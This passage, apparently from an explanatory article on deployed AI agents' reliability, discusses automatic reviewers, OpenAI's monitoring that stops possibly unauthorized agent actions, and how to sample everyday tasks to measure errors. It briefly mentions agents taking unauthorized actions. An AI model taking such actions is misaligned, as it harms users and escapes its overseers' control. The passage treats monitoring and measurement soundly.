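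An automatic reviewer isn't subject to fatigue, and in OpenAI's test it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3%. But a product with a reviewer is a different system from the model alone, so users need the score for the combination they will use.

### Evidence from everyday use

There is little public data on how often deployed agents fail, what interrupts them or how much damage their errors cause. Computer Agent Arena comes closest, but its users were testing agents on temporary machines, not relying on them to get work done.

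Developers are in a better position to collect such data. OpenAI says it monitors Astra-class models in everyday use and automatically stops actions that may be unauthorized. But monitoring for misbehaviour can miss ordinary errors, such as booking the wrong night. To measure reliability, a developer would also have to sample ordinary tasks at random, record every interruption and ask users whether the result was right, because counting only complaints would miss failures that nobody noticed.
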